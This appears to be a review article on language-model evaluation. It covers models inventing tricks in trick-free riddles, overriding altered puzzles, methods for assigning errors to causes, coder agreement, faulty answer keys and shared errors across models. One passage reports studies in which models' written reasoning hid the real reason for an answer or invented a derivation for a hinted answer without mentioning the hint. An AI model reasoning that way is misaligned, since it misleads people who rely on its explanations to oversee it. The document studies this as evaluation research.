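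Of the models' errors on trick-free riddles, 90.8% came from inventing a trick. The researchers compare this with people's errors on the genuine riddles, 57.6% of which came from being too literal. Because the two percentages come from different riddles, they don't show that models are more prone to one kind of error on the same material. It is fairer to compare all answers to the trick-free riddles. About 45% of the models' answers were wrong because of an invented trick, while people used a trick in only 11.6% of their answers, even counting any that were right.

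Part of the human advantage may come from how the researchers ran the test. People saw both kinds of question in one session, so they could learn that some had no trick, whereas the researchers gave the models each question separately. On genuine riddles, the comparison favours the models, because the researchers excluded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle but kept the models' answers to riddles that might have been in their training data.

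There is some reason to expect a trick, since riddle-like questions on the internet usually have one and "How is this possible?" suggests that there is something to explain. The researchers consider this objection and reply that the models still failed to check whether the question needed a trick. The human results support their reply, because people read the same misleading wording and usually answered literally.

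### When an unnecessary trick still works

The researchers had planned to accept only the intended answer to each question, but they noticed that some other answers also worked, so they used more permissive scoring for their main results. For the trick-free cowboy riddle, for example, permissive scoring accepts the answer that the horse is named Sunday and the cowboy left on Monday, because this trick, though unnecessary, doesn't contradict anything in the question.

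Under permissive scoring, an answer can use a trick and still count as right. Models used tricks in 49.7% of their answers to the trick-free riddles, and about one in ten of the answers that used tricks counted as right.

Strict scoring lowered people's accuracy from 50.5% to 36.7% on riddles and from 80.5% to 77.4% on trick-free versions. All nine models still did much better on riddles than on trick-free versions, so the main result doesn't depend on which answers the researchers accepted. After allowing for differences between riddles, a model's odds of answering correctly were about 11 times as high on a genuine riddle as on its trick-free version under permissive scoring, and 14 times as high under strict scoring.

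The division between literal and inventive answers is less clear. The answer key labels the answers to several real riddles as literal, such as "a kitten" for something that looks and acts like a cat but isn't one. The percentages for types of error depend on these labels, so they are less certain than the accuracy scores.

### Testing for remembered riddles

The researchers tested whether the models had memorized the riddles by giving them the first 40% of each one and asking them to continue it word for word. They measured how much of the original wording each continuation reproduced in the right order. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, while Qwen3.5 did so for only one of the 30. All nine models completed the riddle about an echo, which speaks without a mouth and hears without ears.

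Models that reproduced more riddles also solved more of them. For individual riddles, an increase of one standard deviation in how well a model recalled the riddle was associated with 43% higher odds of solving it and 24% lower odds of solving its trick-free version. A model that started with a 50% chance on each would then have about a 59% chance on the riddle and a 43% chance on the trick-free version.

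This is good evidence that memory contributes to the error, because a riddle that is easy for a model should not make its trick-free version harder. But the effect is small compared with the 30-point gap between models and people on trick-free riddles. Llama 3.3 70B reproduced only three riddles and still got half the trick-free versions wrong. A model can remember an answer, or just the usual style of riddle answers, without remembering a riddle's exact words.

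A model that remembers a riddle doesn't always make the error either. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but answered 86.0% of the trick-free versions correctly, compared with 34.6% for Claude. The researchers don't attribute Gemini's result to extra reasoning, because they report that none of the models used a thinking mode.

All the answers were open-ended, so these error rates may not carry over to multiple choice. If the literal answer is one of the options, the model doesn't have to generate it. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* compares 27 models with and without answer options and finds that reasoning models are especially good at using the options to reach a right answer. But a test could also include the answer to the original riddle as a wrong option, and a model that remembers that answer might choose it.

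### Why the same models can be too literal

Inventing a trick and taking an ironic remark at face value could both come from relying on the form of a question, though they seem like opposite errors. A model that relies on form gives a question that looks like a riddle the kind of answer that usually follows riddles, and it takes a remark that looks ordinary literally. In both cases, it gives too little weight to the detail that should decide the answer, such as "Monday" in the cowboy riddle or John's victory in the race.

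### Altered logic puzzles

*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found the same weakness in a wider range of puzzles. It used 25 well-known puzzles and 149 altered versions with different answers. General models were nearly perfect on the originals but got many of the altered versions wrong. OpenAI's o3 did best with 59.7%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o got only 29.5%.

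One of their puzzles has three ants at the corners of a triangle. In the usual version, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version, all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they can't collide. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. One reply included the explanation that the phrase was taken to mean each ant picks a direction at random, so the model had processed the altered wording but replaced it with the familiar one. The altered wording is odd, though, and a person might also suspect a mistake.

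Another puzzle is a variation on the one about the frozen river. On a hot, rainy day, the dog crosses without using the bridge or getting any fur wet, and the solver has to say whether it is more likely that the river is frozen or that the dog is bald. The correct answer is that the dog is bald, so the remembered answer, that the river is frozen, is now a distractor. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues rewrote 43 of their more open-ended puzzles to limit the possible answers, in some cases to two options like these.

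They call repeating an old solution "phantom recall" and say it accounts for many of the errors. Their detailed labels describe faulty steps, such as an unsupported assumption or a wrong deduction. These labels don't measure phantom recall directly, because a model could make either mistake whether or not it remembered the original puzzle.

A prompt can reduce the errors somewhat. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues told models to read the problem twice, check their answers, and avoid using memorised solutions or making assumptions about missing information. This raised the accuracy of five smaller open models by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. Because the prompt combined several instructions, we can't tell how much the warning about memorised solutions contributed.

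A remembered solution helps a model when only the story of a problem has changed, but it can mislead the model when the change affects the answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested models on well-known probability paradoxes and on disguised versions with the same mathematical structure. Some of the stronger models recognised the original problem behind the new story. The paper also tested an altered version of the Monty Hall problem. In the classic version, a contestant chooses one of three doors, the host opens another, and the contestant should switch to the remaining door. In the altered version, the contestant should not switch, but several models still recommended switching.

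### Models that override the question

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* that reasoning for longer can make these errors worse. They altered well-known puzzles to make 80 new ones with trivial solutions. In one, a garage with infinitely many spaces is only partly full, and an attendant has to make room for another car. The attendant can direct it to an empty space, but a model may instead propose moving all the other cars. That is the solution to the original puzzle, in which a hotel with infinitely many rooms is full.

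Four of the models could answer with thinking on or off, so we can compare the two settings within the same model, which is fairer than comparing different models. The table shows their accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 tries at each puzzle.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.3 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.9 | 65.6 |

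Turning thinking on lowered accuracy by 20 to 30 points in three models and made almost no difference in Gemini. Jang and colleagues used another model to judge whether the early part of each response took account of the conditions in the question. For Qwen3-32B, the share of responses that did rose from 84% with thinking off to 96% with thinking on, even though accuracy fell. In many cases, then, Qwen's response seems to have taken account of the conditions at first and later dropped them. The evidence for Claude is less clear, because the share fell along with accuracy.

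Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which models override a question:

- A model considers so many interpretations that it abandons the straightforward one. In a version of Fibonacci's puzzle about a growing rabbit population, the rabbits are "permanently infertile". One model dismissed that reading as trivial, treated them as temporarily infertile and calculated the usual growth.
- A model assumes that the question contains a mistake. When a prompt stated that a problem was not the Tower of Hanoi, a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs, a model treated the statement as a typing error.
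- A model follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more noticeable ones.

Suspecting a mistake in the question is sometimes sensible. In one of the 80 puzzles, twelve coins are described as identical, and the question is which one is heavier. The expected answer is that none is heavier, but a helpful reply could also point out that the question is strange.

To test how much this suspicion mattered, Jang and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B altered competition maths problems and told it that the questions contained no typing errors and that it had to follow the instructions. Three versions of this prompt raised accuracy on one set of problems from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.7%. Distrust of the question therefore seems to explain some of the errors, but most remained.

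Limiting the reasoning to 2,000 tokens helped more on the altered problems, raising Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the same set from 29.6% to 51.5%. But its accuracy on the original problems fell from 72.8% to 28.7%, so a short limit is useful only if you already know that a problem has an easy solution.

More reasoning can also help. On another set of altered maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini got 26.5% right at its lowest reasoning setting and 38.5% at its highest. In PHANTOM RECALL, o3 answered twice as many altered puzzles correctly as GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, though the two models differ in other ways. In the study of probability paradoxes, models without active step-by-step reasoning did worst on the disguised versions.

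Extra reasoning may help a model work out a new answer, but it also gives the model more chances to return to a familiar one. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* reports that when OpenAI's reasoning models reasoned for longer, they resisted distractions better than Claude models but relied too heavily on how a problem was framed, for example as a familiar riddle.

### Results from late 2026

Newer models generally do well on both simple questions and trick questions. On SimpleBench, a multiple-choice test with more than 200 questions, the reported human score is 83.7%, based on nine people. The claim on its website that people beat every tested model, including Claude Fable with 81.9%, is now crossed out.

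*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to get every variant right on repeated tries, their average fell to 85.8%. Most of the remaining errors were in visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much more with text than with images.

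These results make it likely, but don't prove, that the latest models would do better on trick-free riddles than most of the models in *The Riddle Riddle*. Neither benchmark compares famous riddles with trick-free versions. The inconsistent results also show that one right answer to an altered riddle isn't enough to establish that a model can answer it reliably, since the model may account for the change on one try but not on another.

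### Would training on riddles make this worse?

*The Riddle Riddle* tested general-purpose models, so we can't tell from their errors whether fine-tuning on riddles would teach a model to expect a trick every time.

Jang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from models given further training in reasoning. They compared a seven-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen model with five models trained by reinforcement learning. On one set of altered maths problems, the Qwen model got 51.5% right and all five others scored lower. On another set, it got 38.0% right and two of the five scored higher. Further training can therefore make a model less responsive to changes in a familiar problem, but it doesn't always. The five models differed in their training methods, and none was trained specifically on riddles.

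*The Riddle Riddle* suggests the opposite use of fine-tuning, training models on riddles together with trick-free versions of them. A model could then lower its loss only by using the details that distinguish the two. Testers would need new riddles, and other kinds of question whose familiar form can mislead, to check that the model had learned more than the particular pairs. Giving the same test to another model before and after training it only on genuine riddles would show whether that training makes it find tricks that aren't there.

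## How an error is assigned to a cause

A wrong answer shows which option a model chose, but not why. Reading the wrong answers and naming patterns in them gives the weakest evidence of the cause. Labelling the wrong options before the test is better, changing one feature of the question is better still, and changing something inside the model gives the strongest evidence.

### Reading wrong answers

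Jiang and colleagues used the weakest method, reading a few examples, to attribute errors on BRAINTEASER to memorisation and misleading associations. Examples such as the frozen river and the eagle are useful for forming hypotheses, but a reader who already suspects memorisation will notice the errors that fit it.

Written rules help researchers read a model's reasoning more systematically. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues split 50 pieces of reasoning about altered puzzles, ten from each of five open models, into sentences. For each sentence, they checked whether the premise was true and whether the conclusion followed. They called a true premise with a false conclusion a "deductive failure". They called a false premise that happens to lead to a true conclusion "fortuitous correctness", which made up less than 6% of steps.

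This procedure finds the faulty step in the written reasoning, but several causes can produce the same step. A model that wrongly assumes the three ants choose their directions at random may be repeating the familiar puzzle or may have misread the new one.

### Labelling wrong options in advance

If researchers label the distractors before the test, as in *PILAPS*, they can't invent a cause to fit an answer they have already seen, and they can count errors of each kind. However, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their error analysis captures outcomes, not the mechanisms behind them.

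The boundaries between labels can also be debatable. *CIBuzzBench* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six general models on 3,001 expressions from the Chinese internet. Each question offers the right English equivalent and three distractors: a literal translation, an answer on a related topic, and a "pragmatic neighbor", which has a similar purpose but a different meaning. Most errors were literal translations or pragmatic neighbors.

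One of the expressions literally means that Yue Lao, a god of love and marriage, has resigned. People use it to say that money now matters more than romance, so the right option is "money over love". All six models chose "cupid quit". Wang and colleagues label that option a pragmatic neighbor and label "matchmaker resigned" as the literal option. But "cupid quit" is also nearly a literal translation, with a Western god in place of the Chinese one, so another labeller could have counted all six answers as literal errors.

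Choosing the literal answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the other meaning. The expression "4000+" is a coded curse on someone's whole family. GPT-5.5 explained this correctly when asked what it meant, but chose "four thousand plus" when it had to pick from four options. It would have received the same error label even if it had never encountered the curse.

### Changing one feature of the question

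If a researcher changes one feature of a question and the model's answer reliably changes, that feature affected the answer. Removing the trick from a riddle and reordering the answer options are both tests of this kind. The method is most useful when the suspected causes predict different results.

In one BRAINTEASER puzzle, a dog tied to a six-metre rope has to reach a bone seven metres away. The correct option is that the other end of the rope isn't tied to anything. The other options are that the rope stretches, that the dog digs a tunnel, and "None of the above". If a model chooses "None of the above", at least four causes could explain the error.

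| Possible cause | Extra test | Result that would support this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The model assumes that something holds the other end | Add that the other end lies loose on the ground | It switches to the right option |
| It prefers the fourth position | Put "None of the above" first | It chooses whatever is now fourth |
| It chooses "None of the above" too readily | Make the rope longer than the distance and offer "The rope is long enough" | It still chooses "None of the above" |
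| It has a different solution in mind | Remove the options and ask how the dog does it | It gives a workable solution that was not among the options |

The last cause, a valid solution that isn't among the options, is easy to overlook. If the dog stands six metres from a post and the bone lies one metre beyond the post, the bone is seven metres from the dog but within reach of the rope. A model that finds this solution might choose "None of the above" because its answer isn't listed. Although the model has solved the puzzle, the choice is still wrong because one of the options, a loose rope, also explains how the dog gets the bone.

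The first test needs a control because the added sentence shares the words "the other end" with the right option, and the model might switch because of those words. A control sentence could say that the other end is painted red, which repeats the words without revealing whether anything holds the rope. If the model switches with that sentence too, the first test is only weak evidence about its assumptions.

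More than one test can also give a positive result. A model that assumes the rope is fixed may score all four options about equally low, and its preference for a position may then determine its answer. In that case, both causes contributed to the error.

*The Riddle Riddle* includes a trick-free riddle about a horse on a rope, which is already an example of the third test except that it has no answer options. Each test needs several runs because a model's answer to the same question can change.

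### Intervening inside the model

Changing the question shows that a feature matters, but not how the model processes it. To study the processing, researchers have to change the model's internal activity while keeping the text the same. Huang and colleagues disabled early layers at an idiom, so their result is evidence that those layers help produce the figurative meaning. A probe such as the one Karamolegkou and colleagues trained is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

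Interventions can mislead as well. A large enough push on a vector, as in the metaphor experiment by Li, Andersen and Lewis, can change an answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction to decide.

These experiments used idioms and metaphors, not puzzles with answer options. To do a comparable experiment on the dog puzzle, researchers would run the model on a version in which the rope is loose, save its vectors at the words about the rope, and insert them while the model processes the original question. If the model then chose the right option, its processing of those words would be a likely source of the error. Inserting vectors from an unrelated sentence would show whether any disturbance at that point had the same effect.

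### What a model's explanation can show

When Panagiotopoulos and colleagues gave the dog puzzle to their trained Mistral model, it chose the right option but followed it with an argument that the dog can't reach the bone. The benchmark counts this as a correct answer, so an analysis of wrong answers would miss it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice lets models solve puzzles for the wrong reasons.

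The model may never have understood the trick and may have chosen the option because it resembled right answers in the training set, but its explanation isn't enough to show this. The explanation came after the answer, so it can't have influenced the answer. The training texts also contained no explanations, so the training rewarded right choices without directly rewarding explanations that agreed with them.

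Panagiotopoulos and colleagues report that a stronger adapter correction, with α set to two or four times the rank, sometimes improved Mistral's answers but made its explanations worse.

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can influence the answer, but doesn't always reveal why the model chose it. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which reordering the options changed models' answers, but the models wrote logical-sounding arguments that hid the real reason for the change. The survey also covers a 2025 study in which models given the correct answer as a hint often made up a derivation for it without mentioning the hint.

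*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model can keep writing out its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer, and that written reasoning tends to reflect how the model reaches its answer when the model needs that reasoning to succeed. Many riddles require little calculation, so a model may be able to choose an option without needing its written reasoning.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) makes the distinction precise. Let P be the prompt, C the written reasoning and A the answer. If the reasoning is faithful, the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning:

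P → C → A

If the reasoning is unfaithful, there is also a shortcut from the prompt straight to the answer. The reasoning is necessary if disturbing it changes the answer. A related measure uses gradients, which estimate how much the answer would change if each token's vector changed slightly. If the answer depends mostly on the prompt tokens and hardly on the reasoning tokens, the model is probably using the shortcut.

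*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists several simpler tests that need no access to the model's internals. They are easy to apply to the dog puzzle if the model reasons before answering. A researcher can ask for the answer without any reasoning, replace the reasoning with meaningless filler, or insert a mistake such as "the other end is tied to a post". If the answer stays the same every time, the written reasoning probably didn't determine it.

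*Position* (2026) describes a test that changes the question instead. The researcher changes the factor that is decisive in the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For example, if the reasoning is that the dog can't reach the bone because the rope is shorter than the distance, the researcher can lengthen the rope to eight metres. If the model still answers that the dog can't reach the bone, its answer did not depend on the rope's length.

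*Lie to Me* (2026) cites work in which different measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data, so anyone who claims that a model's reasoning is faithful should say which measure they used.

### Agreement between coders

Someone has to decide whether an answer relied on a trick or a step contains an unsupported assumption. If two people applying the same definitions often disagree, the percentage of errors assigned to each cause depends on who labeled them.

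The share of cases on which two coders agree is a misleading measure, because they can agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each coder used the labels equally often but at random.

Suppose two coders sort 100 wrong answers into "literal" and "other". They both choose "literal" for 70 and "other" for 10, and disagree on 20, with each calling 10 of those literal. They agree 80% of the time. Each used "literal" for 80 answers, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. If each coder had used the two labels equally often, the same 80% agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

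In *The Riddle Riddle*, coders agreed less about how an answer was reached than about whether it was right. The kappa between the model that coded the answers and a person was 0.90 to 0.93 for whether an answer was right and 0.81 to 0.83 for whether it relied on a trick. For two people who coded the human participants' answers, kappa was 0.79 to 0.88 for whether an answer was right and 0.77 to 0.78 for whether it relied on a trick.

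The model's coding was not blind, however, because its instructions marked the trick-free questions and included a note that the trick no longer applied. For the main results, the model also had a list of acceptable answers, each labelled as literal or inventive. If the person used the same list, some of the agreement between the model and the person came from the list and not from recognising the same reasoning independently.

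Agreement was lower for the finer categories in PHANTOM RECALL, where Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that GPT-4o matched human coders on 71% of its judgements about reasoning steps. Their automatic check of final answers matched people about 96% of the time. They don't give a kappa for the 71%. If that figure covers their five main categories, and the human coders used each category about as often as the published totals suggest, chance agreement would be around 32% and kappa a little under 0.6. At that level, the labels would be adequate for describing broad patterns but not reliable enough to trust for any single step.

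When coders score on a scale, a weighted kappa counts close scores as partial agreement. Wang and colleagues had people and a model rate explanations of internet expressions from 0 to 5, and the weighted kappa was 0.75.

High agreement shows that coders apply a definition the same way. They could all agree that "None of the above" is the option for solvers who give up and still be wrong about why a model chose it.

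### When the answer key is at fault

Some recorded errors come from the benchmark rather than the model. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of fault. The question may have several valid interpretations while the answer key accepts only one answer, the key may be wrong, or the grading may reject a correct answer, such as "4.00" in place of "4".

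The first kind needs care with riddles, which are written to have two readings. A BRAINTEASER puzzle is faulty if a sensible reading makes a different option at least as good as the one in the key, not just because it is ambiguous.

Panagiotopoulos and colleagues found such items when they reviewed their models' mistakes after the organisers released the labels. Some reworded questions no longer matched their answer key, and the researchers considered many others ambiguous enough for people to answer inconsistently. In these cases, their best model either detected a contradiction and chose "None of the above" or gave an answer that fitted the changed question.

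This can be consistent with the benchmark's own validation, in which annotators accepted 99% of the originals, all the rewordings and 97% of the context reconstructions. The annotators checked random items, while the competitors checked only items their models had missed, where faulty keys should be more common. The best Mistral models missed 36 of the 216 test items. If 3% of the 216 were faulty and the models missed all of those, faulty items would account for nearly a fifth of the misses.

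The annotators found no faulty rewordings, which is harder to reconcile with the competitors' complaint. If a third of the 102 sampled items were rewordings, the annotators checked 34. Even if 8% of all rewordings were faulty, a random sample of 34 would contain no faulty ones about 6% of the time. The annotators also judged whether the puzzle and its answer made sense together, and someone who already knows the answer may not notice that a changed word allows another reading.

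The competitors had their own bias, since every fault they found excused one of their models' errors. They also give no examples for others to check. One visible slip is in the dog puzzle, where a distractor is about how "the horse" reaches "the hay". This doesn't affect the correct answer, but it makes that distractor easier to reject.

A fairer check is to have people answer the questions without seeing the key. In *CIBuzzBench*, three annotators did this for 300 questions and chose the keyed option in 95.3% of their 900 answers. All three chose the keyed option for 90.7% of the questions, and all three chose the same option, keyed or not, for 91.7%. So they all chose the same unkeyed option on about three questions, and these are the most likely to have a wrong key.

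### Audits of other benchmarks

Faulty keys are common enough to matter. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes an audit that removed 3,634 of 69,168 benchmark items, or 5.3%. The share removed ranged from 0.6% to 18.2% across benchmarks. Of the problems found, 12% were items with several correct options and 9% were items with none. Translated benchmarks were particularly prone to problems because translation can change which answer is right, as rewording can in BRAINTEASER. *Jais 3* also cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors.

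The audit couldn't detect faults in items that all the selected models had answered "correctly". The review of BRAINTEASER errors also missed any items where the model's answer matched a wrong key. Correcting only the items a model got wrong can raise its score but never lower it.

Automatic methods can narrow the search. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) compares the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks. Item response theory estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the probability of a right answer is

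P(right) = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how well the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is negative, stronger models do worse on the question, which may mean that the key is wrong. Of the 200 questions that the audit flagged most strongly, 95% were real faults.

An automatic audit could flag a sound question as faulty because strong models answer as if it contained a trick. Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on trick-free riddles than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so people would still need to check the audit's results.

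Automatic signals also miss many faults. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) compared its signals with expert reviews of 373 MMLU questions. The experts had found nine faulty questions, and each signal flagged two to four of them.

### Scoring questions with several defensible answers

The simplest solution is to rewrite or remove the question. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded a puzzle whenever a model gave an unintended but valid answer. But revision can introduce new problems. *BenchMarker* (2026) reports that revising HellaSwag reduced the share of questions with several correct answers from 18% to 4% but raised the share with grammatical mismatches between question and options from 68% to 79%.

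Another solution is to accept every defensible answer. For the genuine cowboy riddle in *The Riddle Riddle*, the permissive key accepts the answer that the cowboy arrived at midnight as Sunday began and left that morning, even though it doesn't involve a horse called Sunday. The researchers added such answers after seeing the responses, so they could have favoured one group by judging its answers more generously. They reduced this risk by also reporting the strict scores.

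Disputed questions can also stay in the test as a separate group. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) mentions a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, that sorts the questions into verified, revised and uncertain. A benchmark can then report accuracy as a range. Mistral answered 98 of 120 sentence puzzles correctly, or 81.7%. If four of its 22 errors were on disputed questions, its accuracy would range from 81.7%, with those four answers counted as wrong, to 85.0%, with them counted as right.

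If enough people have answered each question, a model could instead receive credit equal to the share of people who chose the same option. This avoids having to pick a single correct answer, but it gives credit for common mistakes. On a genuine riddle, where many people miss the trick, the most popular answer may be the literal one.

Even a few faulty answer keys can distort an analysis of causes. If 30 questions in a 1,000-question test have wrong keys, a model might be marked wrong on all 30. Those questions would then make up 10% of its errors if it missed 300 questions in total, but 60% if it missed 50. For a strong model, analysts should therefore check the key before looking for a cause.

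## How error patterns are compared across models

You can compare two models by error rate, the share of all questions a model answers wrongly, or by error composition, the share of its wrong answers that falls into each kind of error. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 40% |
| Literal share of errors | 60% | 45% |
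| Literal errors per 100 questions | 6 | 18 |

A larger share of Model A's errors are literal, but Model B gives three times as many literal answers. Likewise, on some items in *PILAPS*, literal answers made up a similar share of errors for models and people, but the two groups made very different numbers of literal errors.

The two models' errors also come from different questions. Model A probably misses only hard ones, while Model B's 40 errors include many easier ones. If the hard questions have more tempting literal options, a larger share of Model A's errors will be literal, even if both models would choose alike when they miss the same question. Comparing only the questions that both models missed avoids this problem, but leaves few questions when one model is strong.

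When a model guesses, its errors are spread about evenly across the kinds of distractor, so they give little evidence of which kind misleads it. In *ADAGE* (2026), a benchmark of analogies, the three kinds of distractor each accounted for between 26.9% and 34.4% of errors in Arabic. In Amharic, where the models scored near chance, the range was only 32.4% to 34.7%.

### Near-synonyms and literal options in CIBuzzBench

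CIBuzzBench, by Wang and colleagues, tests models on Chinese internet expressions. A wrong answer can be a literal translation, an option on a related topic or a near-synonym (a "pragmatic neighbor"). The table shows results with English instructions. The error rates are 100 minus the published F1 scores, which should be close to accuracy because the researchers shuffled the options.

| Model | Approximate error rate (%) | Most common wrong option |
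|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0 | Near-synonym |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.9 | Near-synonym |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 17.6 | Literal |
| GLM-5.2 | 17.7 | Literal |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.1 | Near-synonym |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20.3 | Literal |

Claude and DeepSeek are the easiest pair to compare because they make almost the same number of errors. If one kind of error makes up a noticeably larger share of one model's errors, that model also makes that kind of error more often.

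DeepSeek makes more literal errors than Gemini, which follows from their very different error rates and the order of the three kinds of error. The related-topic option was the least common error for every model. Literal errors must therefore make up more than one third of DeepSeek's errors, or at least 6.8 per 100 questions, and less than half of Gemini's, or at most 6.0 per 100 questions.

The same reasoning doesn't show that Gemini makes more near-synonym errors than DeepSeek. Gemini makes at least 4.0 per 100 questions, but DeepSeek could make as many as 10.2. A model whose errors are mostly near-synonyms may still choose near-synonyms less often than a model whose errors are mostly literal.

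With Chinese instructions, literal errors made up a smaller share of all errors on average, and near-synonym errors made up a larger share. Wang and colleagues warn that this change in the mix of errors doesn't mean models made more near-synonym errors. For example, GLM-5.2's error rate fell from 17.7% to 15.6%, so its near-synonym share would have to grow by about 14% for the number of those errors to stay the same.

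Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 2,401 of the benchmark's expressions and tested it on the other 600. It scored 86.7 on choosing the right option, compared with 54.6 on the full benchmark before training. GPT-5.5 scored 87.6 on the same 600 expressions without fine-tuning. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B separately to explain the expressions, a model judge rated its explanations 2.17 out of 5, almost the same as the 2.16 before training. Human ratings rose more, from 1.84 to 2.60, but stayed below GPT-5.5's 3.13.

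Two models can have nearly the same error rate even when one has learned much less about the expressions. GPT-5.5 drafted all the options before people corrected them, so the correct options may share a style that Qwen3-8B learned to recognise. Giving the trained Qwen3-8B the options without the expression would test this.

### Do models miss the same questions?

Models with the same error rate can miss different questions. Three of the Mistral models that Panagiotopoulos and colleagues trained each answered 98 of the 120 sentence puzzles correctly. Two of them each got 34 originals and 31 context reconstructions right, while the third got 32 and 34.

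A measure called error consistency shows how far two models' failures coincide. Researchers first used it to compare image classifiers with people, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, describe how it works for language models. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong. The measure then applies Cohen's kappa, the same correction as for human coders, with the chance agreement calculated from the models' accuracies p_1 and p_2:

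c_exp = p_1 p_2 + (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)

kappa = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose two models have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.7 and agree on 80% of questions. Then c_exp is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, and kappa is 0.18 / 0.38, or about 0.47. Out of 100 questions, both models are right on 65 and both are wrong on 15. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on only 6.

Kappa can't reach 1 when the two models' accuracies differ. Even if the weaker model missed every question that the stronger one missed, they would agree on 90% of questions and kappa would be 0.74. Kappa can therefore be well below 1 even when the stronger model misses no question that the weaker one gets right.

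### Do they choose the same wrong option?

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even if one model chose the literal option and the other a near-synonym. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) instead measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, using published answers from two leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option (%) | Expected from random choice (%) |
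|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60.0 | 33.3 |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3 | 12.7 |

The second baseline is lower because most of those questions have ten options. Models agreed more often when they were similar in size or came from the same developer. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

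Goel and colleagues combine both ideas in a measure they call CAPA. It uses the probability that each model gives to each option o, so that a model torn between two readings counts as partly agreeing with both. Observed agreement is the average over all questions of

sum over options of p_1(o) × p_2(o)

For questions with k options, the expected agreement is

m_1 m_2 + (1 − m_1)(1 − m_2) / (k − 1)

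where m_1 and m_2 are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. The kappa formula then works as before. If only the chosen options are known, each gets a probability of 1.

In the earlier example, with four options per question, CAPA is 0.52 if the models chose the same wrong option on all 15 questions they both missed. It is 0.38 if they did so on nine, and 0.29 if they did so on five, the number expected by chance. CAPA is still above zero in the last case because the models miss the same questions more often than chance predicts.

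Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models, comparing each with models of similar accuracy from other developers. More accurate models made more similar errors. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and question difficulty explained little of it.

More recent models also share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 general models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 four-option questions. When models failed on a question, they chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote among the 15 was right on 84.3%, less than the 90.5% Gemini got alone.

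### How much agreement should we expect?

Random choice is too low a baseline for shared errors, for the same reason that an even spread is too low a baseline for literal errors. Suppose three quarters of wrong answers go to the most attractive distractor and the rest divide equally between the other two. Two otherwise unrelated models will then agree 59% of the time when both are wrong, which is almost exactly the average on Helm. The agreement on Helm could therefore come from the distractors rather than from anything specific to language models.

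*ADAGE* measures the share of wrong answers that fall on the most-chosen distractor and treats 33% as an even spread. That baseline is right only when many models fail. If one model fails, the share is always 100%. If the failing models choose distractors at random, the share averages 67% for two models and 63% for three. If the 87% for Colombian law is this kind of share, it should be compared with a baseline well above 33%.

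Some shared errors come from the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that 37 models all missed. The key was correct for most of them. But on seven questions in the test, at least 36 models chose the same option and were marked wrong, and in six of these the key was wrong or more than one option was right.

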